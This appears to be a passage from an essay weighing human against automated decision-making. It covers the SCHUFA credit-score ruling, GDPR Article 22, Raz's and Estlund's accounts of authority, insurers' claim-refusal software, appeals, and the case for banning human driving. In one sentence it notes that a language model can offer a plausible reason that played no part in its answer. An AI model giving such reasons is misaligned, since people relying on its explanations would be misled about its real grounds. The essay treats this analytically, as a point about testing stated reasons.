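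The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

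The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee at the end of the process. But it doesn't settle how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply, and how often loan officers agree with the score is an unreliable measure of that reliance. Suppose a score is right about 98 of every 100 applicants. A careful loan officer would agree with it about 98 times, and an officer who approved or rejected applicants by score alone, without reading their files, would agree 100 times. A court would need to know what the officer did in the two or so cases where the score was wrong.

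### Being right and being in charge

Neither law contains an argument for preferring a person, and the philosopher Joseph Raz's view of authority seems to favour whoever gets better results. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one party normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons they already have by following the first party's directives than by deciding alone.

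Raz uses the example of an arbitrator whom two people ask to settle a dispute. The arbitrator must consider the reasons that already apply to the two people, and the decision then replaces those reasons. Someone who reopened the argument each time they disliked the decision would lose the benefit of having an arbitrator. Similarly, a doctor who reconsiders every answer from a more accurate AI may lose most of its advantage.

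This view doesn't require blind obedience. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of them a decimal, and gets a whole number, anybody can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum, even if the error is tiny. An authority might be binding except where its mistakes are clear. If an AI refused to cover a pregnancy test on the grounds that the patient is male, but the record lists her as female, a reviewer could then reject the refusal without reassessing every other case.

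On Raz's view, a decision-maker has authority over patients only if it helps them act on their own reasons, which concern health, money and perhaps fairness to others who pay into the same fund. Monahan reports that coverage algorithms are trained on data chosen to contain costs. Software that is excellent at reducing an insurer's spending doesn't help patients act on their own reasons, so by that standard it has no authority over them, and neither does a doctor whom the insurer pays to do the same job.

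Raz also accepted that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Choosing a spouse is an obvious candidate. This principle supports a patient's right to refuse a treatment, whatever a machine recommends. It doesn't help to justify California's Act, which gives the decision to a licensed professional rather than to the patient.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people doesn't give someone authority over them. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and imagines someone replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know that an operation would save a patient's life, but this doesn't entitle the surgeon to operate without consent.

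Estlund argues that political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept. Rule by the wise fails this test because reasonable people will disagree about who is wise. Even if everyone agreed that educated people know more, some could reasonably suspect that the educated share undetected biases. For example, the specialists who chose the British liver score's five-year limit had expertise that patients lacked, but younger patients still had grounds to object.

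But Estlund defends democracy partly for its outcomes. He argues that it tends to make better decisions than chance, and better ones than any alternative that reasonable people could all accept. He also describes a flight attendant who takes charge after a crash and orders passengers to help the injured. A passenger who refuses does wrong, and can't escape the attendant's authority by withholding consent. So if enough is at stake, being well placed to help can give someone authority over others.

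Estlund's question applies as much to an insurer's doctor as to its software. A medical licence shows competence, but competence alone doesn't give the doctor the power to decide. The doctor's better answer is that a legislature gave doctors that power by law, though it could pass another law giving the power to software. Estlund's argument therefore bears more on who may choose the decision-maker and the weights it uses than on whether the decision-maker should be human.

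### Accountability, reasons and appeal

Defenders of human decisions often argue that people offer something besides accuracy. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq examined this claim in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), mainly for decisions by governments. He considered accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for the state to treat cases individually, and harmful effects on others. He concluded that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision. Instead, he proposed a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" to address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

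An organisation can be held accountable for a program's decisions, although nobody can punish the program. The organisation can pay a fine or compensation, and its managers can lose their jobs. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a company answerable for how its authorised cars drive, even when there is no driver. KFF describes a US federal case against a company that had allegedly refused claims in bulk without assessing them individually. The company settled, and a fund now compensates patients whose claims the company wrongly refused, whether or not anyone can identify who signed the refusals.

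A person with no real control over a decision can even weaken accountability. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer who has only seconds for each case takes the blame for an error caused by whoever built the system or set the quota.

Reasons help people correct mistakes and decide whether to complain. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that someone who receives an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a formula alone isn't enough. The reasons people give are easier to understand but not always accurate. Judges in the old bail study said they weighed many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor.

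One can check a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. If an insurer refuses an operation because the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy, adding six weeks of physiotherapy to the record should change the answer. A program is easy to run again with one fact changed, which is how researchers found that the liver score treated cancer as a sign of longer life. Nobody can make a doctor forget a case and decide it again. A language model can also give a plausible reason that had no influence on its answer, but this test would reveal that more easily in a model than in a person.

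The case for a human decision-maker is strongest in appeals. Running the same program again on the same data will repeat its mistake, but a person can consider a complaint that the form had no place for a relevant fact, or that the rule itself is unfair. Sarah Meredith, the patient who discovered how much her age counted against her on the liver list, needed someone with the power to hear a complaint about the rule, and the system had no such person. Different software might learn to handle complaints about missing facts. But making an exception to a published rule means setting priorities among people, and they have reason to want someone answerable to them to do that.

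This argument calls for a person at the end of the process, so a machine could still make the first decision. Article 22 allows this under two of its exceptions. The weakness of relying on appeals is that many people never make one. Suppose software wrongly refuses care to 1,000 patients, 10% of them appeal, and the appeals staff correct every error. The other 900 still go without care they should have had. If clinicians instead reviewed every refusal and caught only half the errors, 500 would go without. California's rule does better on these figures, but only if the clinicians read the files.

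### When the person should lose the decision

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard reach the opposite conclusion about driving. In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), they argue that selling driverless cars is unethical as long as the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but that human driving should be illegal once the cars pose less risk to other people. Human drivers would then be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots".

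The comparison with drink-driving makes the argument harder to dismiss as paternalism, because the law bans drunk driving mainly to protect others, even when a particular drunk driver would have got home safely. If a sober driver is similarly dangerous compared with an available machine, the same reason seems to apply. Sparrow and Howard also reject the compromise of having an ordinary person supervise an automated car, since people are bad at staying alert when they have nothing to do. Insurance reviewers with a long list of proposed refusals have much the same problem.

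Even if machines are safer than human drivers on average, that doesn't by itself justify banning everyone from driving. Suppose all drivers cover the same distance, and 90 of every 100 have 1 crash per million miles while the other 10 have 12. The average is then 2.1. The table shows how many crashes per million miles would occur with each of two machines.

| Who drives | Machine with 1.5 crashes | Machine with 0.4 crashes |
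|---|---|---|
| Everyone drives | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Machine replaces the 10 dangerous drivers | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Machine replaces everyone | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The first machine is safer than the average driver, but replacing everyone with it would make most drivers' journeys more dangerous. Banning only the dangerous drivers would prevent more crashes than banning everyone. The second machine is safer than even the careful drivers, so a full ban would prevent the most crashes. On the streets where Waymo's cars operate, their injury rate is less than a fifth of the average driver's, which is closer to the second case. Sparrow and Howard could add that the state can't always tell in advance which drivers are dangerous, and that many dangerous drivers think they are careful.

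Even in the second case, a legislature would have to weigh the crashes prevented against the loss of being allowed to drive. Each careful driver who switched to the machine would avoid 0.6 crashes per million miles, or one crash in about 167 years at 10,000 miles a year. Preventing that crash would be worth 167 years of not being allowed to drive for many people, if the crashes were serious and a cheap robotaxi were always a few minutes away. It might not be for the rancher in Oklahoma, who lives a 2½-hour drive from his clinic.

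Sparrow and Howard's argument also depends on how much less often automated cars injure pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles than human drivers do. Because they rely on the danger to others, they can't count injuries to the driver, who may have accepted the risk. Waymo's record suggests that people in other vehicles have gained less safety than Waymo's passengers have. The law also mostly lets motorists drive heavy cars, although lighter ones would do less damage to a pedestrian. Legislatures have never required everyone to use the safest available means of transport, so anyone proposing a ban on human driving would need to say how much extra risk is too much.

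Both the ban and California's Act would assign decisions to people or machines as a class, but they differ in whether new evidence could change who decides. Sparrow and Howard would keep unsafe machines off the road and later take unsafe people off it, and new crash data could change their answer at any time. California's Act would not let software refuse care, however accurate it became. A legislature that distrusted the evidence in 2024 could have kept the same rule but ordered a review after five years, and required insurers to record how often refusals by each kind of decision-maker were overturned on appeal.
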